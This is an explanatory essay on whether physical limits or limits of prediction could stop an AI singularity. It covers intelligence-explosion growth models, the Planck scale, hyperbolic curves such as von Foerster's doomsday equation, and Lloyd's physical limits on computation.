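# Can the limits of physics or of minds stop an AI singularity?

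## What is the AI singularity, and what would it mean for something to limit it?

The AI singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves so fast that it far exceeds human ability and earlier forecasts stop being useful. The usual proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Nobody knows how long such a loop would run. Some of the things that might stop it are physical limits that no engineer can change, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Others are just slow steps in the process, such as the months it takes to train a new model.

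### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Good (1965) made an early argument for the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

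Good's argument does not include rates. Solomonoff (1985) added some in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. At the time, the price of a given amount of computation halved about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this pace depended on how many computer scientists were at work. Adding as many artificial computer scientists as there were human ones would cut the halving time to two years. Cheaper computation would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computation cheaper still. Starting from ten thousand human-level machines and spending ten million dollars a year on more, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after about eleven years. He took this as a sign that the equations fail somewhere before that date, but thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold in those eleven years.

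The term dates to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied it to machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized a broader version. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes exponential progress across all information technology, ending in a merger of people with their machines. Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, and he stood by that date in a later interview with the radio programme Science Friday.

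### Three things people mean by the word

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Most arguments about limits concern three of them, and an argument that works against one may not apply to the others.

Good's meaning is runaway self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the core sense in *The Singularity* (2010), where he uses the word for an explosion driven by such self-improvement, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

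"Singularity" has a different meaning in mathematics, where it is a point at which a quantity grows past every finite value, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Some growth equations reach such a point at a definite date. Chalmers quotes a simple version in which computer speed doubles after two years of work. If the workers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates will stay finite, though steep enough to look vertical. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, expresses uncertainty about whether anyone in the field believes growth will become infinite.

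Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which an observer's model of the future is no longer useful. This is a claim about the limits of forecasting, and it would hold even if the machines progressed smoothly.

Sandberg complains that the name often leads people to assume, wrongly, that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the strong versions of these ideas contradict each other. Anyone who extends a smooth curve of chip improvement to the year 2099 claims to see past the horizon, and also assumes that smarter-than-human researchers would not speed the curve up. In Yudkowsky's description, the intelligence explosion produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits, so the claim already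 allows for such limits. One of Sandberg's nine meanings requires a limit, because it defines the singularity as the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to level off.

### Superintelligence, and where AI stands now

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across a very broad range of cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else does not count. People disagree about how capable a superintelligence must be, which matters here because any proposed limit has to be compared with that threshold. Chalmers suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts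 working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

In December 2026 AI is below that bar, though by more in some areas than in others. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues list a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. AI has also proved theorems that specialists had long wanted, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups and a result that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time. It does a growing share of AI research, writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them, so a weak form of Good's loop is already under way with people still involved.

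### Measuring the distance

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million.

A count of FLOP alone leaves out improvements in software. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later someone finds a method that gets the same performance from half as much. Training with 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP before, so the company's *effective compute* has doubled without any new chips.

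Genewein and colleagues use the same idea to estimate recent progress. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these make effective compute grow 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. The uncertainty is large. In one estimate they cite, the algorithmic factor is 6, which would double the annual growth factor.

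However, effective compute is an input, and people care about the output. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability rises in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Forethought's 2026 study adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI system good at work whose quality nobody can score cleanly. Room for ten more OOMs of effective compute therefore does not mean that AI could become ten billion times cleverer, and it is unclear what that would mean.

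### Three ways to be limited

"Limit" is about as loose a word as "singularity". It can mean a ceiling, a level of performance that nothing can pass, however long progress continues. Kurzweil tells a parable about lily pads that double in number every few days. While they cover less than one percent of a lake, the owner decides it is safe to go on holiday, and comes back a few weeks later to find the lake full of pads and the fish dead. Kurzweil uses the story to show that exponential growth is deceptive, but it also shows that a ceiling can be too high to prevent harm. The pads could never grow past the shore, but that limit was still about seven doublings away when the owner left, too far off to save the fish.

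A slowdown, by contrast, is anything that makes each further step take longer than it otherwise would, whether or not there is a ceiling. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so growth never has to stop, but its percentage rate sinks towards zero. The research organisation Forethought has looked at how long each round of the AI feedback loop takes. According to its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training a new leading model takes about three months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Better AI could shorten both. But if each round has some minimum length and improves the AI by a fixed percentage, growth settles into an exponential, which might still be very fast but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

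A slowdown mostly changes when AI reaches a given level, while a ceiling limits the level it can ever reach. This distinction matters little if a slowdown is extreme enough. If each further order of magnitude of progress took a thousand years, few people would care whether there was also a ceiling. A ceiling on one technology may also be only a slowdown for AI as a whole. Silicon chips, for example, have a best possible design, but AI could progress past that limit if some other kind of hardware did better.

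A prediction horizon limits how far ahead someone can forecast, but it doesn't prevent what lies beyond it, just as a storm can arrive without being forecast. If nobody can see past a certain point in AI development, that undermines confident forecasts of superintelligence and of a plateau equally. Someone who argues that the future is too unpredictable for a singularity is describing a singularity in Vinge's sense of the word. A prediction horizon can also limit an AI's own forecasts. If some things are unpredictable for every observer, a superintelligence has less of an advantage over people on those questions than its general ability would suggest.

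### Why the height of a ceiling matters

A ceiling at any height rules out the infinite kind of singularity, but its effect on runaway self-improvement depends almost entirely on how high it is. The logistic equation, the standard equation for growth under a ceiling, illustrates why. If A is the current level, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate without a ceiling, the actual growth rate is k(1 − A/K). Growth runs at 99 percent of its unlimited rate at a hundredth of the ceiling, 90 percent at a tenth, and 50 percent at half. A ceiling six orders of magnitude above the current level slows growth by one part in a million, which is too little to measure.

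A ceiling changes the forecast for superintelligence in two situations. If it lies below the level superintelligence requires, superintelligence never arrives. If it lies only slightly above that level, within about an order of magnitude, the last stretch takes longer than the trend suggests. A much higher ceiling determines where the process ends but has little bearing on whether AI passes human ability on the way.

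This assumes that growth follows a logistic curve. Forethought's 2026 study points out that the drag on growth could also come from the strain of managing an increasingly large and complex system, which could halt progress well before any theoretical optimum. That would be a second, lower ceiling, and it would need its own evidence, because the existence of the higher ceiling doesn't show that a lower one exists.

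In 1993, Vinge considered the possibility of a low ceiling. Some researchers then suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge wrote that hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful machines but no singularity. This was the right kind of argument because it put the ceiling below the level a singularity would require and gave a mechanism and a date. The date turned out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has kept growing about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

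Several limits could also apply at once, and progress would stop at the lowest one that nobody can get around. Forethought's 2026 study lists the limits of reasoning itself, the energy and matter within reach, silicon, neural networks and the available training data. These could lie many orders of magnitude apart. Forethought's 2025 analysis gives a rough estimate for the physical limits. Using only energy captured on Earth, improvements in software, chip technology and chip production together could raise effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude before reaching them. At a steady tenfold increase a year, that would take about 23 years.

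## What does the Planck scale have to do with an AI singularity?

The Planck scale is the length, time and energy at which quantum mechanics and gravity matter equally and current theories stop being reliable. In discussions of AI, some people treat it as the ultimate limit on technology, arguing that nobody can build a part smaller than the smallest possible length. Others use it as an analogy, comparing the failure of physicists' models at the Planck scale to the failure of forecasts at Vinge's prediction horizon.

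The first idea has little bearing on AI. An atom is about 25 orders of magnitude wider than the Planck length, and a computer built from atoms reaches other limits long before that one, including a cap on operations per second that depends on its energy. The analogy is more useful because it raises the question of what to conclude when a model breaks down.

### Where the Planck length comes from

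Max Planck proposed his units in 1899, before general relativity or quantum field theory existed. He wanted units that did not depend on human artefacts such as the standard metre in Paris, so he built them from constants of nature. These are c, the speed of light; G, which sets the strength of gravity; and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, which sets the size of quantum effects. NIST's *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) gives c as exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and G as 6.674 × 10^-11 m^3 kg^-1 s^-2. The Particle Data Group, which compiles reference data for physicists, lists ħ as 1.055 × 10^-34 kg m^2 s^-1.

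To get a length from these, the kilograms and seconds have to cancel. Multiplying ħ by G removes the kilograms and leaves m^5/s^3. Dividing by c^3, which has units of m^3/s^3, leaves square metres, and the square root of that is a length:

Planck length = √(ħG/c^3) ≈ 1.6 × 10^-35 metres

Light crosses this distance in the Planck time, √(ħG/c^5), or about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. The same constants give a mass, √(ħc/G), of about 22 micrograms, which is enormous for a single particle. Its energy is about two billion joules, roughly what a car's full tank of petrol contains.

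So far this is only arithmetic with units. Jacobs (2025), in *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?*, points out that other constants give other "natural" lengths. Replacing G with the mass of the proton gives a length about 19 orders of magnitude longer than the Planck length, and quantum gravity plainly does not dominate at that length. The case for the Planck length needs a physical argument, and the usual one involves black holes.

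Seeing finer detail takes more energy. Quantum mechanics blurs the position of a particle of mass m over a distance of about 2πħ/(mc), its Compton wavelength. Locating it more precisely takes enough energy to create another particle of the same kind. A heavier particle has a shorter Compton wavelength, so it makes a finer probe. Gravity sets a second length, the Schwarzschild radius, 2Gm/c^2, which grows with mass. A mass squeezed within that radius becomes a black hole. The two lengths are equal at just under two Planck masses, where both are a few Planck lengths.

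Past the Planck scale, extra energy makes a collision worse at probing small distances. Casadio, Micu and Nicolini (2014) explain in *Minimum length effects in black hole physics* that a more energetic collision would produce a bigger black hole, not a smaller particle. *Planck Length and Cosmology* (2007) gives a rule of thumb by which an experiment designed to resolve a hundredth of a Planck length would be sensitive only to distances of about a hundred Planck lengths.

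### Is it the smallest possible length?

Nobody knows whether anything can be shorter than the Planck length, though popular accounts often state as fact that nothing can. The black-hole argument concerns what anyone could measure, and a limit on measurement does not show that space comes in smallest pieces, or even that present theories give wrong answers at that scale. Jacobs quotes the physicist David Tong, who observes that general relativity correctly predicts that a collision far above the Planck energy forms a black hole.

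Jacobs examines five arguments that theory breaks down at the Planck scale and finds none of them conclusive. The best one starts from the fact that quantum calculations about gravity pick up more and more correction terms at short distances, which become unmanageable around the Planck length. It depends on the assumption that ħ plays the same role for gravity as for every other field. No experiment has tested this assumption, though it seems modest.

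Even if the arguments work, several of them show only that something new must happen by the Planck length, and it could happen at larger lengths. If space has extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes might form at energies close to those of existing particle colliders. *Physics on Smallest Scales* (2012) allows a minimal length anywhere from the Planck scale up to 10^-19 metres, a range of about 16 orders of magnitude, and notes that no experiment had yet detected a signal of quantum gravity.

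Many physicists are more confident than Jacobs that a minimum length exists. *Black Holes as a Gateway to the Quantum* (2020) calls it a genuine prediction of all the available approaches to quantum gravity. Casadio and colleagues say much the same, and cite loop quantum gravity, a theory in which areas and volumes come only in discrete amounts. Jacobs replies that these theories do not fix their smallest length. Physicists have to assume a value or measure it, and in string theory it could be well above the Planck length. So most physicists expect their theories to fail at roughly the Planck length, but whether space has a smallest piece is an open question.

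### The analogy of two walls

*From Planck's Wall to AI's Singularity*, an essay by Hooper on the Times of Israel's blog site, compares the Planck scale and the AI singularity as two barriers to human understanding. Hooper says models fail at both, because describing space below the Planck length is like dividing by zero, and people's ability to predict a superintelligent machine breaks down in a similar way. Tools fail too, since no microscope can resolve anything below the Planck length and no human mind can keep pace with an AI that keeps improving itself. Hooper also finds both barriers humbling, and suggests that people may be to future machines what bacteria are to people.

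Hooper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The Planck scale is grounded in physics, whereas critics regard the singularity as speculative and unfalsifiable. The two barriers also lie in opposite directions, since the Planck scale is approached by going to smaller lengths and the singularity by increasing AI capability. Only the singularity has ethical stakes, including human extinction.

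This is reasonable as a comparison between two horizons, except that Hooper assumes space-time is known to have a grain. The word "wall" is misleading, because a horizon does not stop what lies beyond it. Space may well continue below the Planck length whether or not anyone can describe it. If the black-hole argument is right, it also applies to every observer with every possible instrument, whereas Vinge's horizon applies to people looking ahead from before the event. An AI that exists after the event might forecast its own next year without much difficulty.

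### What an infinity in an equation means

Some growth models do something close to the division by zero that Hooper mentioned. In exponential growth, the familiar kind, a quantity's increase is proportional to its size. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a bank account that grows by 1 percent a year. The percentage stays the same, and the balance is finite on every date.

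In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the size of the thing growing. A simple example is

dx/dt = kx^2

where x is the level of AI relative to today, so that x = 1 at the start, and k is 0.1 per year. At first x grows at 10 percent a year. By the time x is 10, it is growing at 100 percent a year. Dividing both sides by x^2 and integrating gives 1 − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x = 1/(1 − kt) = 10/(10 − t)

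The level is 2 at year 5 and 10 at year 9. It reaches 100 about five weeks before year 10. At year 10 the denominator is zero and x is infinite.

With a hard cap, x follows this curve until it reaches some maximum and then stops. A cap of a million stops it about five minutes before year 10, and a cap of a trillion stops it a third of a millisecond before year 10. Raising the cap a millionfold therefore delays the end of growth by only about five minutes, and someone watching the curve during year 9 could not tell which cap applied. A smoother cap changes little. With a cap of a million, if growth slows in proportion to how much of the cap x has used up, as in the logistic equation, x passes half a million about an hour after year 10. A cap as low as 2, however, ends the growth at year 5, before the steep part begins.

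No AI will improve ten-thousandfold in an afternoon, because training runs take months. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that studied the long-run growth of the world economy, makes this point about growth models in general. Equations like this one treat innovation as infinitely many, infinitely small steps that spread instantly, but real innovations take time to adopt. Even with such delays, x can get very large. The table shows when x would pass a million and a trillion under several rules, all starting from x = 1 with k = 0.1.

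| Growth rule | Passes a million | Passes a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: dx/dt = 0.1x | year 138 | year 276 |
| Hyperbolic: dx/dt = 0.1x^2 | five minutes before year 10 | under a millisecond before year 10 |
| Weakly hyperbolic: dx/dt = 0.1x^1.1 | year 75 | year 94 |
| Hyperbolic, in steps of three months | year 11.75 | year 12.25 |
| The same, but x can at most double in each step | year 14.5 | year 19.25 |

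Three-month steps delay the steep rise by about two years. A limit on how much each step can achieve matters more, because growth near the cap is then only exponential, and the height of the cap again changes the date by years. So a distant cap hardly affects the date only if growth stays strongly hyperbolic until close to the cap.

Whether and when growth reaches infinity depends heavily on the exponent. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) defines an AI singularity as this kind of finite-time infinity and gives the conditions for it. If the level I grows at least as fast as aI^p with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p−1)), where I(0) is the starting level. With I(0) = 1, a = 0.1 and p = 2, that bound is year 10, as before. With p = 1.1, a weakly hyperbolic case, it is year 100. If growth is no faster than aI^p with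 p at 1 or below, the level never reaches infinity. Falling returns to research would lower p, so even a model that reaches infinity may not do so soon.

In every case, the infinity is a property of the equation. Open Philanthropy interprets it as a sign that the model loses accuracy in conditions where a factor it ignores starts to matter. The model may still work very well while that factor is small, just as Newton's laws work well for trains but badly near the speed of light.

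### A fluid that reaches infinite speed on paper

A recent proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is an unusually clear example. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance that can be divided endlessly. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September 2026, reported that it can, provided a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then wrote it out in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy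 to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

In the proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest, its total energy stays finite, and the singularity forms in a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it in both directions. It turns faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in her arms. Viscosity carries some of this rotation back out, but the inflow makes up for the loss. The radius of the core shrinks as the square root of the time left, and its top speed rises slightly faster than one over the radius. The fast region becomes so small that its energy falls towards zero even as the speed grows without bound.

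The hard part was keeping the outside force smooth. Joining the vortex to the calmer fluid around it leaves an imbalance, and the outside force would have to be infinite to correct it. The proof instead adds brief ripples in a ring around the core, so that the fluid's own motion cancels the imbalance.

No real fluid will reach infinite speed. The mathematics magazine Plus explains that infinity is not physically meaningful, so in some sense the result implies that the equations can break. Real fluids consist of molecules, and once the core is only a few molecules wide, it can no longer be treated as a continuous fluid. Suppose the core is a millimetre wide one second before the critical moment. By the square-root rule, it would be as narrow as a water molecule, about 0.3 nanometres, a tenth of a trillionth of a second before that moment. The continuum model fails before any speed becomes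 infinite, but in this example the core has by then shrunk by a factor of three million.

We know that the equations start to fail at 0.3 nanometres only because we know separately what water is made of. The equations don't include molecules, so nobody could work out that length from the infinity alone.

### The population curve that bent

The best-known infinity in a growth forecast had a date attached, and it has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from most animals because they can communicate and cooperate. More fruit flies in a bottle means more competition for food, but more people may mean better technology and better living conditions, so the growth rate might rise with the population. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his two colleagues tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best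 fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve of the worked example, and it missed the estimates by only about 7 percent on average. It reaches infinity in November 2026. By the paper's reckoning, Napoleon could have used the same method to get the date right to within 30 years.

The title gave the date as Friday, 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that this was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite and expected social, biological or ecological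 limits to intervene. Von Foerster's paper does end by discussing how to hold the population steady, which would have meant cutting the average family to a little over two children.

IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the curve was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many professional projections, but that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. For the start of 2025, the formula gives about 96 billion people, while the actual population was about 8 billion.

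Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because it reached a physical limit. Von Foerster and colleagues had joked that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, but no such crowding was under way when growth began to slow. By Open Philanthropy's figures, annual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. The equation had no term for how many children people choose to have, and better data on food or land would not have supplied one.

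Open Philanthropy's own work makes it harder to dismiss all hyperbolic curves as illusions. It fitted a similar model, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model fit most of that history well and projected that output would become infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. But growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Open Philanthropy thinks this slowdown could be permanent or could be a pause, with AI as the most plausible route to another acceleration. When it added natural resources that the economy could use up, simulated output still exploded but then collapsed.

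### Where would a growth model of AI fail?

Physicists can estimate the scale at which their models fail. Fluid models of water fail at the size of a molecule. Models of gravity probably fail at around 10^-35 metres, and although that estimate is uncertain by 16 orders of magnitude, everyday physics is well outside the uncertain range. The analogy with the AI singularity fails because the growth equation dx/dt = kx^2 gives a date when x becomes infinite, but no value of x at which the equation stops applying.

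Such a value has to come from somewhere else. Jafari and colleagues take theirs from measurable quantities such as a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth, and they show that firm limits on these are enough to rule out an infinity. But they add each limit to the growth equation as an extra fact. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend a hyperbolic curve into an S-shape far below infinity, as frictions typically do in finite natural systems, but they consider it unknown where this would happen for AI that does AI research.

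It is a mistake to believe an infinity in a model, but it is also a mistake, which Sandberg complained about, to dismiss the steep rise along with it. The infinity doesn't show how soon the model will fail. World population was about 3 billion when von Foerster published his curve and about 5.5 billion when it left the curve, so that model failed before the population had doubled. The idealised vortex, whose model also contains an infinity, could follow its equations until it had shrunk by a factor of three million.

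## What is the most that physics allows a computer to do?

A computer's energy caps how many operations it can perform each second, its entropy caps how many bits it can hold, and the speed of light caps how quickly its parts can share results. The caps on speed and memory are very high. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimated that all the world's electronic computers together perform around 10^21, about 30 orders of magnitude less. The speed of light is a much nearer limit, which already affects how engineers design computers and bears on whether a very large machine could think as a single mind.

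### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. The minimum time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state therefore limits how fast it can flip bits.

Quantum mechanics describes a state as a combination of parts, each with a definite energy. Each part has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, E/h times per second, where E is the part's energy and h is Planck's constant, or 2πħ. Only differences between phases can be detected, so a state changes detectably only if it combines parts with different energies, whose phases turn at different rates.

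A quantum state made of equal parts of energy 0 and energy 2E has average energy E. The phase of the first part stays fixed, while the phase of the second makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, at time h/(4E), the relative sign of the two parts has flipped, so the new state is orthogonal to the old one.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that no system with average energy E can do this faster, however many energies it combines. (They count energy from the lowest level the system can have.) Their proof looks at the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t, which is zero when the two are orthogonal. The overlap is a complex number S, and the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero up, leads to

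Re(S) ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im(S)

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. The earliest possible time is h/(4E), which equals πħ/(2E), and the most flips per second is

2E/(πħ)

An older theorem gave a similar limit based on the spread of a system's energies instead of their average. But a system can have a small average energy and an enormous spread, so the older theorem alone didn't rule out arbitrarily fast low-energy systems. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, note that when the spread equals the average, certain states reach both limits exactly.

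Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer that he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass is available as energy, then E = mc^2 = 8.99 × 10^16 joules, and 2E/(πħ) is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Margolus and Levitin found that a system running through a long series of different states goes at half the rate of one switching between two, but a factor of two hardly matters at this scale.

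Splitting the work among more parts does not increase the number of operations a computer can do per second. If Lloyd's computer divides its energy equally among a thousand logic gates, the devices that carry out single operations, each gate runs a thousand times more slowly, so together they do only as many operations per second as one gate with all the energy.

### Does every operation need a new state?

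The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can change state. To derive a limit on computing from it, Lloyd also had to assume that each operation takes the machine to a new orthogonal state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a computer can avoid the limit by violating this assumption.

Jordan's design has an internal clock that is in many positions at once, like a long wave travelling down a track. The track has three stretches, each about as long as the wave. Each position on the middle stretch corresponds to one operation, and the other two stretches have no operations. As the wave moves from the first stretch to the last, the machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many operations the middle stretch contains. The time of each operation is very uncertain, but all the times shift together, so the operations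 stay in order.

Jordan thinks computing speed is probably limited. It is capped if there are limits on how densely a machine can pack its bits and how fast its signals travel, and perhaps also if the forces between its parts have limited strength. He left open whether such a design could cope with noise. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports his conclusion that energy alone does not determine a computer's speed.

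*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example. A qubit is a quantum bit, which can point in any direction on a sphere, though a measurement can reliably distinguish only opposite directions. Suppose a computer reads a long string of zeros and ones and must then choose 0 or n. Its choice is correct if it is not the remainder when the number of ones is divided by 2n. An ordinary counter has to flip at least one bit for every 1 it reads. Sinitsyn's qubit makes only 1/n of a half-turn for each 1, so with the same strength of control it works n times faster. A single measurement at the end gives a correct answer.

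These results make 5.4 × 10^50 an estimate of scale, and a cleverly designed machine might beat it on some tasks. However, *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with even slight random noise across all its possible states never quite reaches the theorem's limit.

### Entropy limits memory

A machine with m switches, each on or off, has 2^m possible states and can hold m bits. More generally, a machine's memory in bits is the base-2 logarithm of its number of distinguishable states. Entropy measures the same thing in different units, so the maximum entropy for a given energy and volume determines the maximum memory.

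Lloyd estimated the most information a one-litre, one-kilogram computer could store by imagining all its mass turned into light and trapped in the box at about 590 million degrees. The light would have enough distinguishable states to store 2.13 × 10^31 bits. A laptop with a one-terabyte drive stores about 10^13. An exact figure would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, but the estimate is not very sensitive to the details. Even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

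The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, applies whatever the machine contains. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

For one kilogram in one litre, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, 11 orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's figure. Lloyd's figure is lower because he counted only the states of hot light, while the bound covers anything that might fit in that volume.

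The original argument for the bound is that an object dropped into a black hole raises the hole's entropy by an amount that depends on the object's energy. If the object had held more entropy than that, total entropy would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Bekenstein and Schiffer, in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, also derive the bound for some kinds of system without using gravity. But Davies, in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information*, calls it a conjecture that lacks a general proof.

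A related limit, the holographic bound, depends only on surface area and allows about 10^69 bits per square metre. A one-litre sphere could hold nearly 10^68 bits, but only if it were a black hole with the mass of seven Earths.

### Could anyone build the ultimate laptop?

Lloyd warned that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". The computer he described would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and someone would have to control every particle in it.

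Heat is also a problem, because a computer that corrects its errors has to get rid of the faulty bits, which carries energy out of the machine. Lloyd calculated that a one-litre laptop at that temperature could radiate these bits away fast enough only if it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations. Even then, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need a kilogram of fresh fuel several times every nanosecond.

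Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that doesn't explode. It has about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop but 19 orders of magnitude above all the world's computers combined. Getting data in and out would be hard. At a trillion bits per second, reading just 10^23 bits one after another would take over 3,000 years.

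Some existing machines reach the quantum speed limit in a narrow sense. In the small quantum computers that Lloyd described, each nuclear spin stored one bit and flipped as fast as the energy of its interaction with a magnetic field allowed. These machines were slow because that energy was a tiny fraction of the energy in their mass.

### A black hole as a computer

Compressing the laptop would shorten the distances its signals travel. The limit of compression is a black hole, which for one kilogram has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about two trillionths of a proton's. The laptop would have the same energy as before, so it could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but its memory would fall to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 one-terabyte drives.

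In principle, a programmer could use a black hole as a computer by encoding the input in the matter that forms it. The physics at the hole's surface would process the information, and the answer would come out in the Hawking radiation the hole emits as it evaporates. A one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for at most 10^32 operations. The world's computers would need about 3,000 years to do that many.

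A black hole could work as a computer only if it returns the information that falls into it, which is unconfirmed, and there is no finished theory of quantum gravity to explain how to program one. Reilly and Lloyd also object on practical grounds that a black hole performs far more operations than it has bits, so errors would soon fill its memory. By their formula, a one-kilogram hole would have to keep errors to no more than about one in 10^15 operations. They add that the hole scrambles its contents so thoroughly that decoding the radiation it emits may be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

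### The fastest single step

In 1962, long before the Margolus–Levitin theorem, the mathematician and biophysicist Hans Bremermann proposed that a computer of mass m can process at most mc^2/h bits per second. For a kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. He reached this limit by combining E = mc^2 with the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and with Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry.

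Critics said that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation. Lloyd explains that it gives the time a state needs to become distinguishable from what it was, not the time needed to measure an energy. Margolus and Levitin add that limits of Bremermann's type apply to the rate of sending bits rather than the rate of passing through states. Bekenstein and Schiffer consider his work partly vindicated, because others later justified a similar limit on communication by sounder methods.

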